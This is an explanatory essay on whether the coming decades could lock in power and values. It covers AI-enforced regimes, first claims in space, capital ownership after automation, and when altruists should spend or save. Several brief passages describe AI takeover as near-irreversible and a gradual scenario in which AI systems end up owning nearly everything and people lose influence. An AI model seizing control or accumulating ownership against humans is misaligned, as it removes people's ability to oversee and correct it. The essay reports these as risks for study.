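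A lasting outcome may not require a single world power. Two countries could agree to give all their military AI systems the goal of upholding the same treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do. The treaty could then remain in force even if both governments later regretted it.

### First claims in space

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a country or company that was first to build industry elsewhere in the solar system could come to dominate all the others without attacking them or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the growth of Russia, which used its military technology to expand about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Modern Russia still benefits from that land, but the tsars and the communists who followed them have both lost power, so their territory has lasted much better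 than their values.

Other stars offer far more resources. About 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output in total. Each probe would carry a "seed", enough information and machinery to build an industrial civilisation from local materials. The energy figure leaves out the hardest engineering, which is slowing the probe down on arrival and building a civilisation starting with only a kilogram of cargo.

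How long the first claims last depends on whether star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If they are, MacAskill argues, the original division could last indefinitely. Whoever is most powerful when settlement begins would keep that power under a rule of finders keepers, as would the richest bidders if the systems were auctioned. Owners might later trade or give away systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems are easier to defend, though they are judging weapons that nobody has designed. An owner would also have to keep the loyalty of settlers so far away that an order takes years or millions of years to reach them.

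An agreement made before anyone can launch such probes might prevent a race. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The last important one had by then been in place for nearly 60 years. An early treaty could at least stop anyone from settling other stars without wide approval.

### Values built into AI systems

AI companies already decide how their models should behave, and those decisions will matter more as people let AI advise governments or command weapons. Suppose a company trains a military AI to obey both the US Constitution and the President. The company also has to decide what the AI should do when the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure the AI must be before it refuses. Rules written for today's models could carry over to far more powerful ones.

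For the values to last, each generation of AI would have to pass them on to the next. Companies currently replace their models every few months and can train the next one differently. The values would become much harder to change once AI systems trained their own successors, or once a law or treaty required every new system to match the old. A mistake by one company also has less effect if a dozen companies build AI with different characters than if everyone relies on the same model.

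People might also lose control without anyone planning it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a scenario from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in which AI makes human work unnecessary to the economy, culture and government. Each handover to AI is voluntary, but those who refuse fall behind, and people eventually have little influence left.

Values could also last because people choose the preferences of new minds. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually choose their children's too. A dictator could then give his subjects preferences that made them sincerely approve of him, and he would not need surveillance. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that made its successors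 agree with it could stop moral progress, even without a dictator.

### Why earlier orders fell

Throughout history, people have tried to entrench their beliefs and power. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 people to eliminate Catharism in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But no government has made itself permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that earlier regimes fell for reasons that AGI could remove. Foreign powers invaded them, leaders died, new technologies spread new ideas, and soldiers changed sides. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials would not age or rebel.

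A regime would have to remove nearly all of these dangers, because a single remaining one can bring it down. If it faces five, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it in any year, it has an even chance of lasting about 140 years. Eliminating four of them extends that to only about 700 years. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift, and a few missed sources would be enough to shorten a regime's life from millions of years to centuries.

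Of the dangers to a lasting outcome, competition from rivals may be the hardest to remove. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that competition can push the world somewhere almost nobody would choose. Farming spread this way, although no one decided that humanity should become agricultural. Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent this except a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders. Defenders have gained the advantage before, with castles and trenches, but only until attackers found an answer. MacAskill suggests that this cycle could end once people have invented every important weapon. Until then, rapid progress might give one group power in the 2030s, but it would also keep giving rivals new ways to take that power.

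Later rulers may also choose to reform. MacAskill thinks most would not, since power is useful whatever their values, and giving it up risks letting an enemy take it. A free society can be locked in at any time, and this is rarely reversed. If the chance of lock-in were 1% a century, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 7,000 years. This makes lock-in likely eventually, but is no reason to expect it in any particular decade. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could not later change.

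Some features of a society may last without mattering much to its future. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might have shaped the distant future, if the country reaches superintelligence first and AI then enforces institutions based on their liberal ideas. Those ideas have survived for about 250 years, but Americans have changed them greatly, and they abolished the slavery that the founders' Constitution protected. In Maravia, the ruling party might keep its name, flag and anthem for a thousand years while everything about its citizens' lives changed several times. Someone who foresaw in 2038 that these symbols would last would know almost nothing about how good Maravia's future would be. To matter in the long term, a lasting feature has to affect how well people live, as control of the army, ownership of resources and the design of new minds would.

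### Decisions that cannot wait for wiser AI

If superintelligence turns out to be aligned, people could ask it how to share power or govern space, so the only preparation worth doing now might seem to be work on alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see little value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster, or in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology.

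Seizures of power are different because they could happen before superintelligence arrives. A group might use less capable AI to take over a country and would then control the superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. Some preparation also takes years, because governments need time to negotiate treaties and officials need time to learn. The politicians and company heads in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken their posts some time earlier.

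Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling them all. If the value of resources rises with their square root, the guaranteed share is worth

√0.2 ≈ 0.45

of the whole, while the gamble is worth 0.2. Once one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise believable in advance. The same logic applies within a country, where almost everyone would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but those who expect to gain such power will resist limits on it.

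These arguments are strongest if AI advances from human level to far beyond it within a few years. If that takes several decades, governments could negotiate treaties and replace bad leaders along the way, often with the help of better AI.

### Whether lock-in would come in the 2030s

AGI would not immediately make a permanent institution possible. Finnveden and colleagues expect that developing AI with sufficiently stable goals could take additional time, and interstellar settlement first requires a large industry in space. But a regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

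This works only if the danger keeps falling. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the 40 after that, and so on. Their chance of never losing it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%.

If the risk instead stays at 10% per decade, the first rulers have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. So an event could decide the outcome long before that outcome is secure, but only if the rulers learn to protect themselves faster than new dangers appear.

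Leaders would have reasons to try to make their institutions last. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI makes wars and shifts of power happen much faster, leaders may need far more stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had built those institutions, making them last longer might take little extra effort. Much longer lifespans would also give leaders a selfish reason to care about the distant future.

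MacAskill's claim is about this century, not the 2030s specifically. In August 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, a ruler would still need automated forces to secure lasting control, and a country that still had human soldiers and officials in 2040 would keep an important safeguard. In the 2030s, a group is more likely to gain a position from which it could build a lasting order than to make that order permanent. AI takeover is the main exception, since it could be irreversible almost at once.

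### Pandemics and great-power war

Engineered pandemics and war between great powers could also end civilisation or change who controls it. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and an engineered pathogen might spread faster and kill nearly everyone it infected. MacAskill and Moorhouse link this danger to the coming decades because AI-driven progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise needed to build a weapon. The same progress could improve defences, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, better protective equipment and early detection of new pathogens. The risk would be highest if weapons improved first. Unless progress in biology accelerates rapidly, this argument is no reason to think the 2030s will be more dangerous than the decades before or after.

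The argument about war is similar. Nuclear war has been possible for decades, so that risk alone is no reason to think the 2030s matter more than other decades, but rapid progress in AI makes two causes of war more likely. A country might attack a rival that it expects to develop effective missile defences, before it loses the ability to retaliate. A leading power might also fight to stop another from overtaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that today's nuclear arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, even in a full-scale war, but that arsenals many times larger could. They expect the industrial growth needed to build such arsenals only after AI and robots can replace most human labour.

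## The argument for owning capital before AI replaces most labour

The distribution of shares, land and businesses might also become very hard to change, and many more people own these than could hope to command an AI army or write a constitution for AI to enforce. L Rudolf L argues in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay on his blog No Set Gauge, that once AI can replace human labour, people who already have capital will have a lasting advantage over those who don't.

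Money often fails to buy results today because talent is rare, hard for outsiders to judge and not always for sale. Samuel Langley had generous funding for his flying machine, yet the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat him to powered flight. AI would remove much of this difficulty, because anyone who could pay for the computing power could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as they liked.

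People without money would lose influence at the same time. Most people's income and bargaining power come from their work, and talented outsiders rise by founding companies or making discoveries. An investor who could have AI run hundreds of start-ups would not need human founders. Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens. Since the Industrial Revolution, strong countries have needed educated and fairly free workers, who could go on strike. A government that got its income and its army from AI would not need their skills or cooperation. In Rudolf's best case, the result resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on income from AI instead of oil, but hardly anyone can rise above the position they were born into.

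Rudolf doesn't tell his readers to save. He writes that he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay, and he thinks the years before AGI are a great time for ambitious projects. Others have concluded anyway that they should save, which depends on some economics that he only sketches.

### How easily machines can replace workers

Capital is everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. In developed countries it has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, according to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute heavily or something like a major war intervenes. Trammell and Patel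 think this probably hasn't been true so far but will become true.

Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms change their mix of capital and labour when relative prices change. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about 2. If firms need workers and machines in nearly fixed proportions, the elasticity is well below 1, and extra machines quickly lose their value because there are too few workers to use them.

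If capital per worker grows by a factor k and the elasticity σ stays constant, the ratio of capital income to wages grows by a factor of

k^(1 − 1/σ).

If capital per worker doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital relative to wages falls to a quarter of its former level, so owners' total income relative to workers' halves. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls only to 71% of its former level, and owners' relative income rises by 41%. The table starts from a capital share of 40%.

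| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after capital per worker grows 10-fold | After it grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 99% |

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in past economies are well below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. When rich people accumulated capital, they therefore pushed up wages and pushed down their own returns. Trammell and Patel expect this correction to stop once robots and AI can do people's work, because a robot is useful even when nobody is free to operate it.

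No economy has yet passed that point, and they don't predict when one will. Their argument is a reason to own capital before automation, whenever it comes. It supports hurrying to buy before the 2030s only when combined with a forecast of early AGI.

### Who would own the capital

A high capital share produces great inequality only if few people own the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

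In practice, people hold very different assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and 42% of Americans own no shares at all. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that American households hold. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make firms much more productive, but a cheap house in Kansas City would not add to what those firms produce.

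Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two people have equal wealth and both earn 20% a year on it. If one saves 90% of her income and the other saves half, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year, and after 30 years the first is about eight times as rich as the second. Rich people also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that small savers cannot. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

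Rudolf expects inequality to freeze instead. As Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises his view, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate. That would hold only if everyone could buy the same assets and saved the same proportion of their income, and neither is true today.

In the very long run, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to belong to people who started out rich, saved most of their income and invested roughly by the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth. Someone who stakes everything each time has a higher average result but almost certainly ends up with nothing. People who are not already among the richest would need to take more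 risk than the Kelly rule allows to catch up with those who are. Trammell and Patel tell such a reader, "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up". The advice is meant for someone seeking a large share of the world's wealth and would be terrible for anyone who wants a secure old age.

### Diminishing returns, land and obsolescence

Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but he objects that Trammell and Patel jump from there to an economy in which workers earn almost none of the income. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever.

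Capital keeps growing only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward savers for waiting. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it, and savers might want another 3%. The machine then has to earn at least

30% + 3% = 33%

a year, however many machines already exist. If returns ever fall below that level, investors stop adding capital and its share settles at perhaps 60%, 70% or 80%. The fast progress that makes workers easy to replace also makes last year's machines obsolete, so it raises the return that investors need.

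Whether returns would stay above 33% depends on how fast robots could build their own replacements. Returns would be about 100% if this took a year, but about 20% if it took five, which would be too low for accumulation to continue. Nobody has built such robots, so both figures are guesses.

Scarce land or energy could also lower returns on capital. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive no more than about 5% of world income, so they think this limit is probably a long way off. They agree that resource owners would receive most income if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world. But rent goes to landowners, so a shortage of land would not necessarily help workers.

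Albrecht's correction matters more for workers' living standards than for their relative position. Suppose output grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages still grow by a factor of

10 × 30/60 = 5,

while owners' income grows by a factor of 10 × 70/40 = 17.5. Workers become much richer and fall far behind at the same time.

### Whether people will still pay for human work

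Even if machines could do every task well, they might not replace people in jobs where customers want a human. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, called these jobs the relational sector. The sector includes performing and any other job in which customers will pay more to have a person involved. For example, AI might handle all of a doctor's forms and phone calls, but patients might still pay for her to give them the diagnosis and support them through it.

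Imas and his colleagues asked people how much real money they would pay for an art print. People offered much more for a unique print if a human had made it than if an AI had. When told there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI-made one. Imas concludes that buyers valued a connection with the artist.

Even a weak preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how with a simple formula for a person's wellbeing, where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work she consumes:

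u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can add up to ten units of wellbeing, and human work can add at most one. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to consumers, human work receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Its share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, not because they like human work more.

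Trammell doesn't expect this, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend all their extra income on singers. But singers still earn a negligible share of income, because people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as other companies developed new drinks. AI could invent new goods faster than people do.

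Human attention is also limited, so if machines offer better experiences, people give up more by spending an evening with a human performer. Trammell thinks many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver and would not switch back even if the driver were free. Some machine-made goods may also stay valuable however many there are, because armies, law firms and advertisers want more of them whenever their rivals have more.

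These examples show how easily substitutes can reduce the share of one product in fixed supply. They are weaker evidence about human company, because people may refuse to accept a substitute, as they did when Imas offered them a unique print. But we can infer little about accountants or drivers from one experiment with prints. Imas admits that economists have almost no data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved, and Trammell said in the same interview that it could go either way.

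Even if the labour share stays high, most workers may not benefit. Trammell points out that a few star entertainers could earn nearly all labour income.

### Comfort and larger aims

How much wealth people would need depends on what they want it for. A pleasant, secure life might cost very little in a world of abundance, and someone who already owned half a planet would live hardly any better with a whole one.

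Rudolf estimates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take 16 years if their wealth doubled every year, but about 375 years if it grew by 3% a year. People without savings could therefore rely on charity only if growth became explosive and the rich were willing to give. Otherwise they would depend on their governments.

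Savings would be most useful to an ordinary person after AI had taken her job but before it had made living cheap. Imas compares this period to the automation of telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, when operators found other work but usually at lower pay. Savings covering several years of expenses would protect her from much of that risk. People in poor countries are more exposed, because their economies have been catching up by bringing modern equipment to low-wage workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once machines can run without workers. A government with little capital to tax could not easily pay its citizens a basic income.

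Some people have aims for which more resources are always useful. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and could use capital to create happy artificial minds. She would value the millionth mind as much as the first. Someone who could buy extra years of life might also always want more capital.

### What $1 million would buy

The world's total wealth is about $500 trillion, so a person with $1 million owns

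$1 million / $500 trillion = 2 × 10^−9,

or two billionths of it. An equal division would give each of the world's eight billion people about $60,000, so she has roughly 16 times an equal share.

Suppose her share grew tenfold, to one part in 50 million. If people eventually divided the 10 billion reachable galaxies in proportion to wealth, she would get 200 galaxies instead of 20. A utilitarian who wanted to fill galaxies with happy minds could do ten times as much good. Other people would still own the remaining 99.999998%, and her wealth alone would give her almost no say in how they used it. She would have to multiply her original share by five million to own 1% of everything.

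A tenfold gain therefore helps her greatly with aims she can pursue with her own resources, but barely helps her outvote or outbid the rest of the world. This does not settle whether she would do more good by giving the million away before the transition.

Increasing a share tenfold is also hard because world wealth grows too. *How to hopefully ethically make money off of AGI* reports that an earlier list of six large technology companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would have returned 60% a year. If world wealth grew by 5% a year, an investor earning 60% would increase her share tenfold in about five and a half years. But an AI-themed index fund suggested at the same time as the list returned only 12% in 2024, and at that rate she would need about 36 years. The successful investors also bought before the market fully shared their optimism. Someone who buys now will increase her share only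 if AI companies do better than investors now expect.

### What could take wealth away

Her wealth will keep its power only if humans stay in control of AI, governments or whoever else holds power continue to respect property, taxes leave most of it in her hands, and she owns assets that gain from automation. Suppose the chances are 85%, 70%, 50% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Then the chance that all four hold is

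0.85 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 18%.

If any failure would cost her everything, the chance of a tenfold gain makes her expected share only 1.8 times the original. The probabilities are invented, and a failure might cost her only part of her wealth, but the calculation shows how several moderate risks can together remove most of the expected gain.

AI systems that took over would have little reason to honour a shareholder's claims. People might also lose their capital without a takeover. In a comment under the essay by Trammell and Patel, one of the researchers who described the gradual loss of human control argues that fast change will create new kinds of capital that no index fund can track, and that AI systems will end up owning nearly everything because they will understand these new kinds better than people do.

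Even if people stay in control, the value of shares depends on institutions that enforce ownership. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that shareholders will one day exchange AI stocks for galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". That is more a dismissal than an argument, but history gives some reason to doubt the belief.

Rudolf cites *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, which finds that every large reduction in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Rudolf takes this as evidence that voters will not choose to equalise wealth. But the same history shows that upheavals can destroy fortunes, and a fast transition to AI could cause a war or an AI-enabled coup.

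The Bolsheviks took Russian landowners' estates without compensation in 1917 and soon cancelled the tsarist government's debts, ruining investors at home and abroad. French revolutionaries seized the estates of nobles who had fled, although the restored monarchy compensated them in 1825. After 1945, American occupiers forced Japanese landlords to sell most of their tenanted land at fixed prices, which inflation soon made almost worthless. Some owners in such upheavals saved part of their wealth because they had moved it abroad or because a later government wanted their support. Neither would help if one government or company came to dominate the world.

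Owners could also lose wealth through legal means. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* imagines that some French nobles had made the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that other nobles lost their property by due process. A company's controlling owners might do something similar to small shareholders, using better AI lawyers than anyone else could afford. The French king protected nobles partly because he needed what their estates produced. A small shareholder in a fully automated economy produces nothing that the government needs. Rudolf's reason for expecting governments to neglect workers therefore also applies to most owners.

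Taxation is the mildest of these threats and perhaps the most likely. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will eventually tax large fortunes enough to bring about equality. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs entrepreneurs might not tolerate immortal owners who do no work. A tax that reduced a fortune's share of total wealth by 3% a year would leave about a fifth of the original share after 50 years.

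Capital can move to avoid taxes, however, and higher returns would help it move faster. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts in two countries. When one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. It takes her about a decade to have twice as much there if returns are 5%, but only a year if they are 100%. They therefore think that heavy taxes on capital would require international agreement. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would make people save less, which would lower wages. This objection matters less as wages become a smaller part of people's income.

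Taxes are mainly a danger for people who try to build a very large share of capital. A progressive tax might exempt someone with $1 million, and she might gain more from the payments it funded than she lost.

### Which assets might gain

Owning the wrong capital could be nearly as bad as owning none. Trammell and Patel favour shares over houses, and private AI companies over public ones, but most people cannot invest in the private companies. They also recommend capital that owners can move abroad if a tax or disaster hits one country. Contracts can also limit investors' gains. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their stake and planned to give the remaining profits to its non-profit arm, but later announced that it wanted to change this structure.

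The companies that develop a technology often don't get most of the profit from it. The railways created far more wealth for people who sent goods by train than for railway owners. The computer boom did not make IBM the dominant company, and Yahoo faded as the internet grew. Alexander thinks Nvidia is a good bet early in the transition. But its main strength is design, which superintelligent AI could do, so an investor would eventually have to switch to physical capital. He prefers index funds, which hold a little of every large company, to trying to pick winners. Bonds pay a fixed sum, so their owners would not share in explosive growth.

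He also expects things in fixed supply, such as land on Earth and authentic historical objects, to become much more valuable if humanity spreads through space. Bitcoin's supply is also fixed, but AI might design a better currency that makes Bitcoin worthless.

An index fund is a sensible choice for someone who wants to keep roughly her current share of total wealth, although she may still fall behind if private companies capture most of the growth. The fund is very unlikely to increase her share tenfold. To try for that, she would have to hold a few risky investments and accept a high chance of losing most of her money, which only makes sense if she could live comfortably without it.

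### Fears of a permanent underclass

Well-off people in Silicon Valley have begun to worry that they have only a few years to escape a "permanent underclass". Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks the future will most likely bring either annihilation, which would make money useless, or such abundance that hardly anyone needs it. He considers it very unlikely that a few oligarchs will end up owning everything. Even then, he argues, most people would be fine because some of the oligarchs would be generous. He jokes that, because the head of Anthropic has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst case is owning a moon in one of that man's galaxies.

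Alexander also thinks people who spend these years trying to get rich are wasting an extraordinary opportunity, because historians will study the people alive now in great detail if humanity fills millions of galaxies. Saint Veronica, for example, is still famous for giving Jesus a cloth on his way to the crucifixion, while everyone has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Alexander suggests making art, discovering something or donating to a good cause instead of working for a slightly larger share of future wealth.

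Alexander's reply is persuasive for a software engineer who has savings and is thinking of giving up work she values to become richer than her neighbours. It is less reassuring for people who have little. Anyone who makes a voluntary pledge could change his mind, and nobody has promised that oligarchs' gifts will reach a laid-off clerk in Manila in the years before abundance arrives. Alexander calls the oligarchic outcome unlikely but gives no probability for it, and his joke about moons depends on explosive growth, which would let oligarchs be generous at little expense. Someone who doubts that such growth will happen still has a reason to save, but not to stake everything on becoming an oligarch.

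## The argument for spending before the transition, and for saving longer

A critic of Rudolf's essay argued that someone with $1 million and altruistic aims should spend it now on influencing how companies develop AI, rather than keep it until after AGI. Money kept until then joins the hundreds of trillions of dollars that everyone else will bring through the transition, whereas only billions now go towards shaping AI. Today the donor can pay people to lobby AI companies to change the rules their models follow, or to commit to which values they will instil. Rudolf largely agrees. He thinks most altruistic individuals and organisations would probably achieve more by influencing AI now than by competing with everyone's savings later.

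This argument is sound, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose donors spend $10 billion on AI safety before the crucial decisions. World wealth is 50,000 times as large, which might suggest that a dollar does 50,000 times as much good now. But most of that wealth won't compete with hers. People use less than 3% of their income for broadly altruistic purposes, and very little of that for the distant future. If most owners after AGI care mainly about life on Earth, she could give up her claims there in exchange for a larger share of everything else. Her two billionths of world wealth might then give her ten times as large a share of the influence over what she cares about, or

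10 × 2 × 10^−9 = 2 × 10^−8.

Now suppose that another $10 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future by one percentage point. Her $1 million would cut it by

0.01 × ($1 million / $10 billion) = 10^−6,

which is 50 times as much. All these inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a combined factor of 50 before saving came out ahead.

The comparison also assumes that a future run by other people would be about as good as one guided by her values. If she thought it would be only 2% as good, preventing a catastrophe would be worth a fiftieth as much to her, and saving would do about as well as giving. Few people are that pessimistic, but a utilitarian who wants to fill galaxies with happy minds might be.

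### Trammell's model of when to give

The model that MacAskill adopts from Philip Trammell uses the standard "isoelastic" form for diminishing returns, which gives

good done at time t = h(t) × x^(1−η) / (1−η).

Here x is the sum that donors spend at time t, and h(t) is influentialness, the scale factor for the opportunities at that time. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Each time spending doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to 71% of its previous value if η is 0.5, to half if η is 1, and to a quarter if η is 2. When η is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and the good done is h(t) × ln x.

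Suppose one donor funds a cause alone and its opportunities never get better or worse. Her fund earns a return of r a year, and each year there is a chance δ that the money becomes useless. The standard solution is to spend this share of the fund each year:

(δ + (η − 1) × r) / η.

With a return of 5%, the best rates are as follows.

| How quickly returns diminish (η) | 0.5% yearly chance that money becomes useless | 10% yearly chance |
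|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep waiting | 15% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 7.5% |

When η is 1, the best spending rate equals the yearly chance that the money becomes useless, whatever the return on investment. A higher return gives her more to spend later, but each later dollar does proportionately less good.

The left-hand column shows why some people favour saving for centuries. If the money is fairly safe and good opportunities will continue, a patient donor should spend very little each year. If returns diminish slowly, she should always wait, an absurd plan because the money would never help anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* popularised the idea. Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

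Other donors can strengthen the case for waiting. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) studies donors who fund the same cause but differ in patience. Impatient donors spend early and use up the best early opportunities. A patient donor can then do more by investing everything and paying for the work after the impatient donors' money runs out. The gain is greatest for a patient donor who holds only a small part of the total funds, because her early gifts would add least to what the others are already spending.

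### What defeats long saving

*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* names three things that could make saved money worthless: an existential catastrophe, expropriation, and value drift, in which the people who control the fund come to want something else. Saving can still be worthwhile if these risks are moderate. Suppose their yearly chances are 0.2%, 0.3% and 1%, or 1.5% altogether. A fund then has about a 22% chance of lasting a century, but if it lasts, it grows 131-fold at 5% a year. Its expected value after a century is therefore about 29 times the original sum.

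Opportunities to do good can worsen faster than investments grow. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) argues against investing money for a century before giving it to the poor. Saving a life through the best charities now costs about $3,500, so $1 million saves about 285 people. Invested at 7% a year, the $1 million would grow to $868 million in a century. But if poor countries became as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $9 million, as it does there today, and the larger fund would save only 96 people.

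The best time to give also depends on η, which measures how quickly returns diminish. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that if η is above 1, there is a best date to give to people whose incomes are rising, and waiting beyond it does less good. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59, but that figure describes how the value of an extra dollar falls as a person grows richer, so it is little evidence of how quickly returns diminish in AI research.

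The possibility of a decisive period soon is the strongest argument against saving for long, because it raises δ sharply. Todd gives a 40% chance to his fast scenario. If that scenario means that transformative AI arrives within four years and makes savings useless, the chance of this happening is about 12% a year. A donor with η of 1 should then spend about 12% of her fund each year, instead of the half a percent that suits a calm century. Even if she is unsure that the 2030s will be decisive, she should spend much faster than Trammell's patient philanthropist.

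### A five-year example

Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give now or in five years, and her fund earns 10% a year after inflation. It would grow by a factor of

1.10^5 = 1.61.

Let p be the chance that the transition comes first and makes the money useless, and q the value of later opportunities relative to present ones. Saving does more good only if

(1 − p) × 1.61 × q > 1.

If later opportunities are just as good, q is 1, and saving is worse than spending once p exceeds about 38%. If they are half as good, the left-hand side is at most 0.81, so saving is worse even if there is no chance of an early transition. If they are twice as good, saving is better until p reaches 69%.

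She doesn't need to know q exactly. MacAskill gives two examples in which the best option today is worth 1. If the best later option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, its expected value is 1.25, and she should save unless p exceeds about 50%. If the chance of 2 is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, and giving now is better even with only a 5% chance of an early transition. Her decision can therefore depend more on what she could fund in 2031 than on when AGI arrives.

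Todd's 40% is just above the 38% threshold, but it is far too imprecise to settle the question. The transition also might not make money useless at once. If she could still spend half the fund just as effectively before that happened, the threshold would double to about 76%. She can also decide again each year instead of committing to wait five years. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if the chance of losing the use of the money in that year is below about 9% and the opportunities are not getting worse.

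Some of what she buys will lose its value before the transition, which is a reason not to spend everything at once. A briefing for a minister may be worth little after the next election, but a technique for detecting deception in AI may still work years later. These differences are lost when the value of present opportunities is given as a single figure.

### Models made for AI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model a single funder who wants AGI to go well. Each year the funder divides money between research, influence and saving. Research means the ability to make AGI go well if the funder fully controls the system. Influence means control over how AGI develops, for example through personal contacts or laws. Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness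 along an S-shaped curve, so extra work achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again.

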